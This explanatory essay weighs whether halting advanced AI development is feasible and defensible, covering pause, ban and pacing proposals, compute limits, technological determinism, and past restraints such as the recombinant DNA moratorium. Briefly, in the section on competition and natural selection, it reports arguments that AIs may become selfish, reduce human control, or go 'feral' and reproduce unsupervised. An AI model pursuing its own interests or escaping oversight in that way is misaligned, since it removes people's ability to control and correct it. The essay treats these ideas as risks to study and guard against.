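# Whether the development of advanced AI can be halted, and whether halting it is right

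## What a halt to advanced AI would involve

A halt to advanced AI is an agreed or enforced stop, of any length, to training AI systems more capable than the existing ones. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories for a six-month pause, and it returned in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower progress. Critics object that nobody could carry out a halt and, separately, that it would be wrong to try. Supporters and critics have often had different ideas of what would stop. David Manheim, who took part in a written debate on the subject in 2023, concluded that many opponents were "opposed to something different than what supporters were interested in suggesting", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*.

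### Training, inference and compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, computers run the model on huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the parameters slightly to improve its output. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. Inference means running the trained model, for example to answer a question typed into ChatGPT, and does not change the parameters.

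Both activities use compute, which is computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single calculation on numbers with a fractional part. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or four million billion billion operations.

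Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because algorithmic efficiency improves and the same capability needs less compute every year. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares a cap on compute to a cap on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so the term refers to different models over time (in 2023 it meant GPT-4). Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. None exists yet, but many leading companies have said they aim to build it within the coming decade. The campaigners quoted in Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cited these plans as their reason for acting.

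### AI that helps to build its successors

The question became more pressing in 2026 because AI systems now do a good part of the work of making the next ones. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

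These are a company's figures about its own product, and Anthropic concedes that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain. People there still choose which problems to work on. But using AI to develop AI is common across the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI tools as a routine part of writing training code, designing hardware and generating training data. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation.

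The end point of this trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. Even partial automation matters for a halt. A company that pauses alone for a month today falls about a month behind. Rodriguez argues that if a rival's AI could do all the research, the same pause might put the company several months behind, though she adds that nobody knows whether this would happen.

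A less obvious consequence is that a rule can no longer safely rely on the distinction between training and inference. A finished model that writes code and runs experiments for its developer is doing inference, but it is also helping to build the next model. A halt that covered only training runs would let that research continue.

### Pause, ban and pacing

A pause is a halt with a planned end date or a stated condition for ending it. A ban is a halt required by law with no planned end. Pacing means slowing frontier development without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

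Suppose the government orders a one-year pause at a company that runs a popular chatbot and is training a stronger one to replace it. The simplest version of such a pause comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The company would have to use all of its compute for inference for outside customers. The chatbot would stay available, and businesses could keep building products with it. The company would have to stop training the replacement and stop using its own models for research, since that is inference for internal use. Some progress would continue. Staff could still find ways to run the old model more cheaply, and the company might stockpile training data for when the pause ends.

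Under a ban the chatbot also stays up, but the replacement never arrives. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely), have drafted the rules that such a regime might use:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.
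- Any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, must sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Research that advances towards superintelligence, or that would help people evade the inspectors, becomes illegal.

The ceiling is low enough that the company in the example could not repeat some training runs that developers have already completed, such as DeepSeek-R1's. Scher and colleagues set it there because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute. They also want to restrict research because it could lead to such methods. Which research to forbid remains unsettled, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how inspectors might check such rules, deliberately leaves the question open.

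Pacing delays more capable models. AI Futures Project suggests that a company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities by about as much as another 5% of compute would. Amodei instead wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. He says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

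So all of these would leave present chatbots in place. In 2023 Manheim came across people who wanted to go back to pre-GPT-4 AI, but that demand is much rarer.

The differences between the three are sometimes small. If the 70% in the pacing rule were raised to 100%, the rule would become a pause. A pause whose condition nobody can meet is hard to tell from a ban, and some of the best-known proposals come close to that. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a call for a "prohibition" on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Because the prohibition would end if those conditions were met, the signatories were strictly asking for a pause. Scher and colleagues also intend their halt to end once it is safe to do so, but they think that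 could take decades. This is why Anthropic insists that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides.

### What "feasible" could mean

Whether the development of advanced AI can be halted depends on whether anyone could enforce a halt technically, whether the parties would agree to one, and whether it would last. A proposal can do well on one of these questions and badly on the others.

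Enforcement requires inspectors who can independently determine whether anyone is training a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. They believe their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. Anthropic is more pessimistic, arguing that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever cheats while others pause could take the lead. These views conflict less than they seem to, since Scher and colleagues would have inspectors track the chips rather than search for hidden runs. Much then depends on whether governments could find nearly all the chips that already exist.

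Agreement depends on what governments and companies want, and even the drafters of the treaty admit that the political will is missing. They say they need almost everyone to join because those outside the treaty could catch up. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no laboratory can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. The early signs from governments were poor. When Amodei proposed pacing, which asks for much less than a halt, President Trump refused and China's *Global Times* attacked the idea as a way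 to hold China back, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

A halt would get harder to maintain over time, because chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient. Astral Codex Ten argues that at some point, perhaps decades away, people could train a dangerous model on laptops, and governments would have to restrict ordinary computers or give up on the halt. This is a serious problem for a ban but a minor one for a two-year pause. Even so, the blog's author could imagine a total stop delaying advanced AI by a few decades.

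The claim that a halt is infeasible means little unless the speaker specifies what kind of halt. One company, for example, could stop training tomorrow. Anthropic makes this point about itself, and adds that the main effect would be to change which company leads.

### What "defensible" could mean

People also tend to treat two moral questions as one: whether a halt would lead to better results, and whether anyone has the right to impose it.

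The main benefit of a halt is time for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, which they call unacceptable. A halt would also postpone the benefits of advanced AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is even roughly right, people would die because of the delay. Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks of their own plan, including damage to industry and financial markets, the loss of America's lead and some added risk of authoritarian abuse.

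Whether anyone has the right to impose a halt is a separate question from whether a halt would have good results. A halt is coercive because it forbids people to do certain research and to use property they have paid for, and it would bind countries that had little say in it. Supporters answer that building superintelligence also imposes something on people who never agreed to it, and the Future of Life Institute complains that companies are pressing on without broad public consent. A halt that saved many lives could still be an abuse if two powerful states forced it on everyone else, and a halt approved by a legitimate vote could still be foolish.

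### How the two halves connect

Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do (philosophers say "ought implies can"). If a halt is impossible, there is no moral case for one, however great the danger. A halt that is possible but difficult could still be a duty, and the effort and sacrifice it would take are then one consideration among others.

Whether advanced AI can be halted depends on who is trying to halt it and when. No single company can stop AI worldwide, but each can stop its own training, and a government can propose a treaty. People can also develop abilities they now lack. Fortune (2026) reported that AI company employees signed an open letter in July 2026 saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asking the US government to help develop them. Someone who accepts that a halt is impossible today might conclude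 that there is a duty to make it possible.

Whether a halt does good also depends on how likely development is to continue despite it, because a halt that only partly works could be worse than none. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that a pause would push work into illegal laboratories and into countries that care less about safety. Anthropic has a similar worry. It would welcome a slowdown in principle, but thinks one that only let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

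Public statements often blend the question of whether AI can be halted with the question of whether it should be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. If authoritarian states stopped too, the first reason would largely disappear, but the other two would remain. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. This is a useful question for any opponent of a halt, because it separates people who think a halt cannot happen from people who would refuse one even if it could.

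### The main positions

The main camps overlap a good deal, and some people belong to more than one.

- Supporters of a ban, or of a prohibition with conditions so demanding that it might last for decades, include Scher and colleagues and the signatories of the October 2025 call.
- Supporters of pacing or a conditional pause include Amodei, AI Futures Project and the leaders of OpenAI, who in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* propose limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people and proof of adequate safeguards at each new level of capability. (Some observers doubt that the companies mean it: the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's June call was genuine.)
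- Those who think a halt wrong include the libertarian Cato Institute (2026), where the argument is that a pause would take the technological lead from defenders and let attackers catch up; others object to the lives lost through delay, or hope that AI will one day surpass humanity.
- Those who think a halt impossible point out, as in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, that nobody can uninvent knowledge once it has spread and that no single regulator commands the race, and some go further and hold that technology follows a course which human choices cannot much alter.

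## The argument that stopping AI means stopping a larger process

Technological determinism is the belief that human choices cannot much alter the course of technology. If it is true, no treaty or inspector could make a halt work, because AI is part of a larger process that nobody controls. Some people who argue this way think the process is the sequence in which inventions become possible, and others think it is competition or economic growth. The difference matters because some of these arguments, if correct, would show that a halt is impossible, while others would show only that it would be temporary or expensive.

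### The technology tree

The boldest recent version comes from the founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate every job in the economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way by banning a technology, but the water gets to the valley floor anyway. Their argument goes roughly like this:

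1. Every invention depends on earlier ones, so inventions can only come in certain orders. (This branching structure is the "tech tree".)
2. Once the prerequisites for an invention exist, somebody soon makes it.
3. Societies with similar problems arrive at similar solutions, because there is often only one efficient solution.
4. So humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, and a ban on AI that replaces human workers can only delay it.

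They cite simultaneous discoveries as evidence that invention follows quickly. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain reportedly ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought that independent multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Their example from AI is that, judging by Nvidia's revenue, enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

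These cases do show that no single inventor is indispensable. If Hall had given up in 1885, the world would still have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. But a halt would stop nearly everyone at once, and nobody was trying to stop work on aluminium, jet engines or telephones.

Suppose, as a toy example, that 20 teams are working on a problem and each has an independent 5% chance of solving it in any given year. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the chance that two or more do is about 26%, so simultaneous discovery would be common. If one team drops out, the chance of at least one success falls only to 62%. If 19 drop out, it falls to 5%, and the average wait becomes 20 years. If all 20 drop out, nobody solves the problem. Frequent simultaneous discovery is therefore a sign that many people were trying, but it is weak evidence of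 how long the invention would take if hardly anyone were allowed to try.

The calculation understates the determinists' case in one respect, because it keeps the chance of success fixed even though tools improve. A lone team in 2050 would probably have an easier job than one today, and a halt has to counter that improvement for as long as it lasts.

The GPT-4 example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people chose to spend a great deal to build the model. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, lists some of the decisions behind the current boom. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although this was not the most profitable choice. Donors gave a billion dollars to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago concludes that general AI is now decades closer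 than it would otherwise have been. That is a guess, and somebody else might well have made similar decisions a few years later. Still, if deliberate effort can make a technology arrive sooner, withholding that effort should be able to delay it.

### Isolated societies

The argument from convergence compares the Aztecs with the Spanish. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the two societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both had irrigated farming, the number zero, currency, bureaucracies and standing armies.

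They also list the wheel among the things that separate civilisations invented independently, which is an awkward example. Drago notes that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but built no carts or wagons, although the Maya had paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people can push carts themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads, not to pull carts. He also points out that the ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and that nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas, he adds, coordinated without ever developing states.

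Even the convergence that did happen was slow. The Spanish came with steel, guns and ocean-going ships, none of which the Aztecs had. If a halt delayed superintelligence by as much as isolation delayed steel in Mexico, its supporters would consider the halt a success.

A determinist can answer that wheeled transport did eventually reach Mexico. Drago calls this answer unfalsifiable, because anyone can say that a missing technology is still on its way. His complaint is fair against the claim that everything arrives eventually, but less so against the claim that inventions soon follow their prerequisites, because history can test that claim. The Mesoamerican wheel counts against it.

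But the Spanish brought wheeled transport to Mexico when they conquered it, which should worry supporters of a halt. This history is quite good evidence that a society without an important technology is at the mercy of one that has it, even if it does little to show that every society develops the same technologies on its own.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a more careful form of the claim that every technology is eventually developed. The conjecture, as given in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), is that "if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

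The conjecture's condition concerns science and technology as a whole. A halt to AI alone would leave physicists, chip designers and software engineers at work, so the condition would still hold. If superintelligence is possible, the conjecture then implies that somebody will get it, or at least the capabilities it would bring. Bostrom's reason is that either people come upon neglected capabilities by an indirect route, or general progress makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. This reasoning fits AI well, and Astral Codex Ten's worry that people might one day train dangerous models on laptops is a special case of it.

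Bostrom does not claim to have proved the conjecture, and he describes two ways it could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop some technology but never do so, even though science continues. A permanent, successful ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second case, so the conjecture is true only if no such ban succeeds. Citing it as proof that a permanent ban must fail is therefore circular. The argument has to depend instead on Bostrom's reason for the conjecture, which supports the weaker claim that a ban on AI gets harder to keep as the rest of technology advances.

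The conjecture also sets no date. It would be true whether superintelligence arrived in 2030 or in the year 12000. In a shorter essay with the same title, Bostrom asks people who doubt that technology will transform human nature whether they doubt its "ultimate feasibility" or only the timescale, and suggests considering fifty years, two hundred years and ten thousand years. The same question is useful for people who think a halt is pointless. A pause of one year, or of the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind, could succeed completely even if the conjecture is true.

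Bostrom is not much of a determinist. He allows that the Industrial Revolution might never have happened if history were re-run, and he says that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. He thinks the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions around them. His later paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers the possibility that some level of technology almost certainly devastates civilisation by default, but it treats that default as a condition civilisation could leave. The paper also repeats his principle of differential technological development, which recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

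Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* uses the image of the tree in a similar way, and proposes mapping the tech tree to locate its dangerous parts in advance. The idea has some merit, because if every invention depends on earlier ones, anyone who wants to prevent an invention can look for a prerequisite that is easy to control. Supporters of an AI treaty think specialised chips are such a prerequisite.

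### Is delay worth anything?

Barnett and colleagues write that bans "will only delay the inevitable", which suggests that a delay matters little. Later in the same essay they argue that full automation is desirable and that people should speed it up, partly because it could bring medical cures that extend the lives of billions of people now alive. Those people benefit only if the cures come in time. Their own argument therefore implies that the timing of AI matters a great deal, and if it matters for the benefits, it matters for the dangers too. They may be right that a delay would do more harm than good, but they would have to show this separately, because it doesn't follow from full automation being inevitable.

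A delay can also change what happens when it ends. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist extends the image of the stream by noting that much of the world's water is not in the sea. Some is in mountain lakes, and some has been frozen for over a million years. The writer also thinks that Britain was bound to lose its empire, but that how it happened mattered enormously. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, whereas in India millions of people had to leave their homes and hundreds of thousands died.

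The comparison proves little about AI in particular, but the conclusion needs only the modest premise that a technology may do more or less damage depending on how well people have prepared for it. A halt would achieve much less if nobody learned anything about safety during it than if researchers used the time to solve problems. The same writer also insists that slowing down has victims, such as people whom self-driving cars would have saved, and does not want the United States to stop alone.

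Drago wants to use the time to steer. Barnett and colleagues say that people could afford to restrict nuclear energy because coal, oil and gas did nearly the same job, and that AI has no such substitute. Drago answers that people can create substitutes. Renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels at first, and governments and investors supported it until it could. He thinks something similar could happen with AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, and with narrow systems that exceed humans in a single field, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. (Drago's own company, Workshop Labs, builds AI that is meant to serve individual users, so both sides of this argument have something to sell.)

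Barnett and colleagues have the stronger argument about the long run. In their example, a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Once full automation works, assisted labour will struggle to match it, and Drago concedes that assistance may not remain competitive on every task. Substitutes for general AI could reduce the pressure to build it for a while, which would make a temporary halt easier to bear but would help less with a permanent one.

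### Competition and natural selection

People seem to have managed to restrain some technologies, such as human cloning and nuclear power. To account for such cases, Barnett and colleagues now claim only that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to whoever adopts it. Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because a determinist can say that any technology people gave up must not have had overwhelming advantages. To avoid this objection, determinists would have to say beforehand which technologies qualify. They do say that AI qualifies, so at least their prediction about AI could turn out wrong.

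Once the claim is narrowed, the shape of the tree has little to do with it. The argument is now about rivals:

1. Several developers compete, and more capable AI gives a large advantage to whoever has it.
2. A developer that stops loses customers, investment or military strength to those that continue.
3. The developers that continue come to replace or dominate those that stopped.
4. So stopping changes who builds advanced AI and does not prevent anyone from building it.

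Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find this argument in a 1993 paper by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, who thought superintelligent machines offered such large gains that people would stop at nothing to be first. The British philosopher Nick Land goes further and treats capitalism as something like an intelligence that builds itself out of markets and machines, using human beings as temporary means. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that became fashionable in Silicon Valley in 2023, is more cheerful and treats the growth of technology as a natural process that people ought to help along. Neither view adds much on whether AI can be halted. Even if capitalism is a kind of intelligence, that would not settle whether governments could forbid it to do one particular thing, and the reasons to doubt that they could are the ordinary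 ones about competition between rivals.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, including AI systems. He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, some survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the features that made the difference. AI systems seem to meet all three. There are many of them, people use and copy some more than others, and developers carry features over into later systems. Since selfish species usually have an advantage over those that are altruistic towards others, Hendrycks expects the most successful AIs to pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

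An AI can be "selfish" in the technical sense used here without wanting anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) classes an AI's behaviour as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand, because this reduces human control.

Hendrycks offers all this as a warning. If competition between AIs is what makes them dangerous, the argument is a reason to restrain that competition, though someone who thinks evolution cannot be stopped might take it as a reason to give up.

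Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, doubt that AI development is comparable to evolution in the wild. They say Lewontin's conditions are minimal, and a process can meet them while being only marginally Darwinian. In the clearest cases of natural selection, variation is blind and mostly small, and individuals inherit their features from a few parents. AI developers can predict the effects of many changes, redesign whole systems at once and copy ideas from their competitors. Boudry and Friederich think AI development is closer to domestication. Farmers have selected animals severely for thousands of years and often made them tamer, because they bred the animals people wanted. Intense market competition could likewise make AI tamer if customers want obedient products.

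They would agree with Hendrycks if superintelligent AIs went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Competition among them would then be truly Darwinian and could gravely endanger human societies. The comparison with domestication is therefore more comforting the more of the breeding people still do. Now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, the comparison is somewhat less comforting than it would have been a few years ago.

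The feasibility of a halt depends more on selection among developers than on selection among AIs, and something like the domestication reply applies to developers too, because laws help determine which companies prosper. If a government would close the data centre of any company that trained a forbidden model, training one would likely put the company out of business. Competition within a single country therefore explains why no company wants to stop alone, but it is no reason to think that a government could not stop them all.

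There is no government above countries to do this. Bostrom observes, in the shorter of his two essays, that when a country or culture adopted policies that stopped growth, others carried on and eventually became strong enough to invade it or force it to reform, as in the Aztec case. He says the problem would disappear under a "singleton", his term for a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level, because it would have no outside competitor. A halt would not need anything so drastic if a few states control the means of building frontier AI and could agree among themselves. Whether rival states would agree, and keep to the agreement, depends on what each expects to gain by cheating.

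The competition argument is a good objection to halts that leave out capable rivals, but it cannot rule out a halt that includes them, because its second step assumes that somebody continues developing AI.

### Growth and the electricity comparison

Some opponents of a pause argue from economic growth instead. Supporters of a halt often describe themselves as friends of technology who want to make one exception, and the growth argument is meant to show that the exception would swallow nearly everything:

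1. AI that can substitute for human labour would raise the rate of economic growth about tenfold.
2. AI would then be responsible for most innovation and most improvement in living standards.
3. So halting AI would come close to halting technology itself, as pausing electricity in 1880 would have held back most of the technologies that later depended on it.

According to Bostrom, the world economy grew by an average of about 3% a year in the three decades before 2007. At that rate, output increases by about a third in ten years, whereas at 30% a year it would increase nearly fourteenfold.

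The comparison with electricity is partly right. Electricity was one technology among many in 1880, and much came to depend on it. A halt would also be hard to confine to chatbots. Developers train robots with the same kinds of chips, partly in simulations, so a limit on chips would slow robotics too, though probably by less, because robotics is also short of data.

However, this argument is about the harm a halt would do, not whether a halt is possible. If anything, it depends on a halt being possible, since a failed halt would not deprive the world of growth. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument from the tech tree. If bans can only delay a technology, then a ban on AI cannot end growth permanently, and the loss is what people miss because that growth comes later. A ten-year delay could still be a terrible loss, but an opponent of a halt cannot consistently claim both that it cannot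 last and that it would end progress.

Since existing models would stay in service, the fair comparison is with a rule in 1880 that let people keep their generators and lamps and find new uses for them, but banned more powerful equipment. Such a rule would have denied people a great deal, since most of the benefits of electricity came later. Whether the same is true of AI depends on how much more people could get out of existing models, which is hard to estimate.

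It is also not certain that growth would speed up so much. Fisher and Severini describe three possible futures. If innovations appear faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up, each innovation makes the next easier and growth accelerates. If the two appear at the same rate, growth stays roughly steady, and if bottlenecks appear faster, it stagnates. They cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and other economists that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so society needs more and more researchers for the same progress. The growth argument depends on AI supplying those researchers. Anthropic has measured how much faster its models can make a training program run, which is some evidence for this in software, but clinical trials and building sites may have bottlenecks that better software does not remove.

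### Forecasts and the philosophy of history

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think that disputes like these are more about history than technology. In their view, someone who expects AI to match humans and transform society has to believe that intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, that the long-run pattern of history will stay much the same, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Someone who calls this inevitable must be certain of all three. Someone who is 80% confident of each belief, and considers them independent, should be only 51% confident that all three are true.

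Sweeping extrapolations also have a discouraging record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal production and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put American internet use at about 92% and still rising. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so the same data can lead people to expect either explosive growth or a plateau.

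Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, and progress since then has weakened some of the doubts they discuss about how capable AI could become. But that progress happened while companies kept investing and governments mostly let them. Extrapolating that trend assumes that both will continue to do so, and the dispute is about whether they could do otherwise.

Individuals can also change the course of events more than the picture of streams and valleys suggests. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five incoming American missiles and judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, a nuclear war might have followed, and it might have ended the scientific effort on which Bostrom's conjecture depends. This makes it hard to believe that humanity's technological future is fixed whatever anyone chooses. But the example gives only limited help to supporters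 of a halt, because Petrov had to make the right decision once, while a halt needs a great many people to keep refusing an advantage for years.

A halt also requires each developer to expect that the others will refuse to continue. Fisher and Severini argue that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They do not measure this effect, but a company that is sure its rivals will continue has a strong reason to continue itself. Drago suspects that the belief is also useful for recruitment, and the Mechanize essay does end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. He thinks people who truly believed in inevitability would have no need to recruit, but someone can think something inevitable and still want it sooner. His stronger point is that few people are able to advance frontier AI, so what those people believe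 could make a real difference.

Determinists are right that humanity is poorly coordinated now, but they tend to treat this as permanent, and it may not be. Bostrom describes a long trend from tribes and villages to nations and then to bodies such as the European Union. He also counts institutions as technology, along with tractors and sorting algorithms. If he is right, the completion conjecture should apply to institutions too, and people who expect humanity to obtain every important capability should expect it to become able to detect forbidden training and enforce an agreement against it. The AI company employees who signed the letter of July 2026 were asking for tools of this kind. The structure of the tech tree doesn't determine whether those tools or superintelligence will come first. A temporary halt, if one could be arranged with the crude tools that exist now, would make it more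 likely that the better tools come first.

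## What past restraints on technology show

People have tried to stop or slow many technologies, and both sides of the argument about AI cite the results. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that societies forgo valuable technologies all the time. Barnett and colleagues say that restraint fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They could both be right if AI offers such advantages and the technologies Grace cites do not. The most informative cases are therefore those where someone could have gained a lot quickly by ignoring the restraint.

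### Technologies that people gave up

Grace's list includes fracking, geoengineering, genetically modified food and human cloning. Her most striking example is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She also points out that technologies can go undeveloped for a long time even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people tend to think.

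Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The United States strictly regulates drugs, housing and nuclear power, and every state makes hair stylists pass a licensing exam. They think much of this regulation does more harm than good, but say it would be absurd to impede medicine and housing and not something that would kill everyone.

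These examples are good answers to the claim that inventions soon follow their prerequisites, but weaker answers to the narrower claim about overwhelming advantages. A strep vaccine would have saved many lives, but it would not have given its makers power over anyone else. Licensing exams for hairdressers make haircuts more expensive without making them scarce.

Grace also replies that AI might not be valuable to its builders at all. Nobody needs a treaty to stop people eating sand, because nearly everyone can see that it's a bad idea. If superintelligence would kill whoever built it, building it is a bad idea too, and people mainly need to learn that. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think the main obstacle is that people don't understand the threat. Grace's argument works only if the danger is close to certain, and Grace accepts that few people are so pessimistic. The leaders of AI companies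 mostly say that advanced AI is enormously valuable and might be disastrous. History has few examples of that combination, and nuclear weapons are probably the closest.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, one of the pioneers, had made a molecule that included the DNA of a monkey virus. A colleague worried that tumour genes from the virus might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg put off further work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

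In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, according to *Trust in Science*, which compares the episode with later debates on gene editing. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

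The pause in certain recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and agreed (not unanimously) to resume the work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. Ordinary experiments needed only standard laboratory practice, while the riskiest needed airlocks and showers on the way out. Some also required weakened bacteria, of which only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH funded the vast majority of this research and could withdraw the money from anyone who disobeyed. Private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Within a few years the dangers appeared minimal, and the NIH relaxed the rules.

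This clearly succeeded as a pause. Its stated purpose was to allow time for a conference on the risks, and it ended after the conference met. It probably also helped that the pause was short, covered only some experiments and came before there was much money in the field. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic methods in November 1974, and Genentech, the first big company to use them, started in 1976.

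Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept limits on their own research, and add that most researchers want to be law-abiding and employed. Berg was more doubtful, writing in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that the same approach would probably not succeed on issues where people had strong economic interests or irreconcilable values. His doubt applies to AI because companies that expect to profit now pay for most frontier research.

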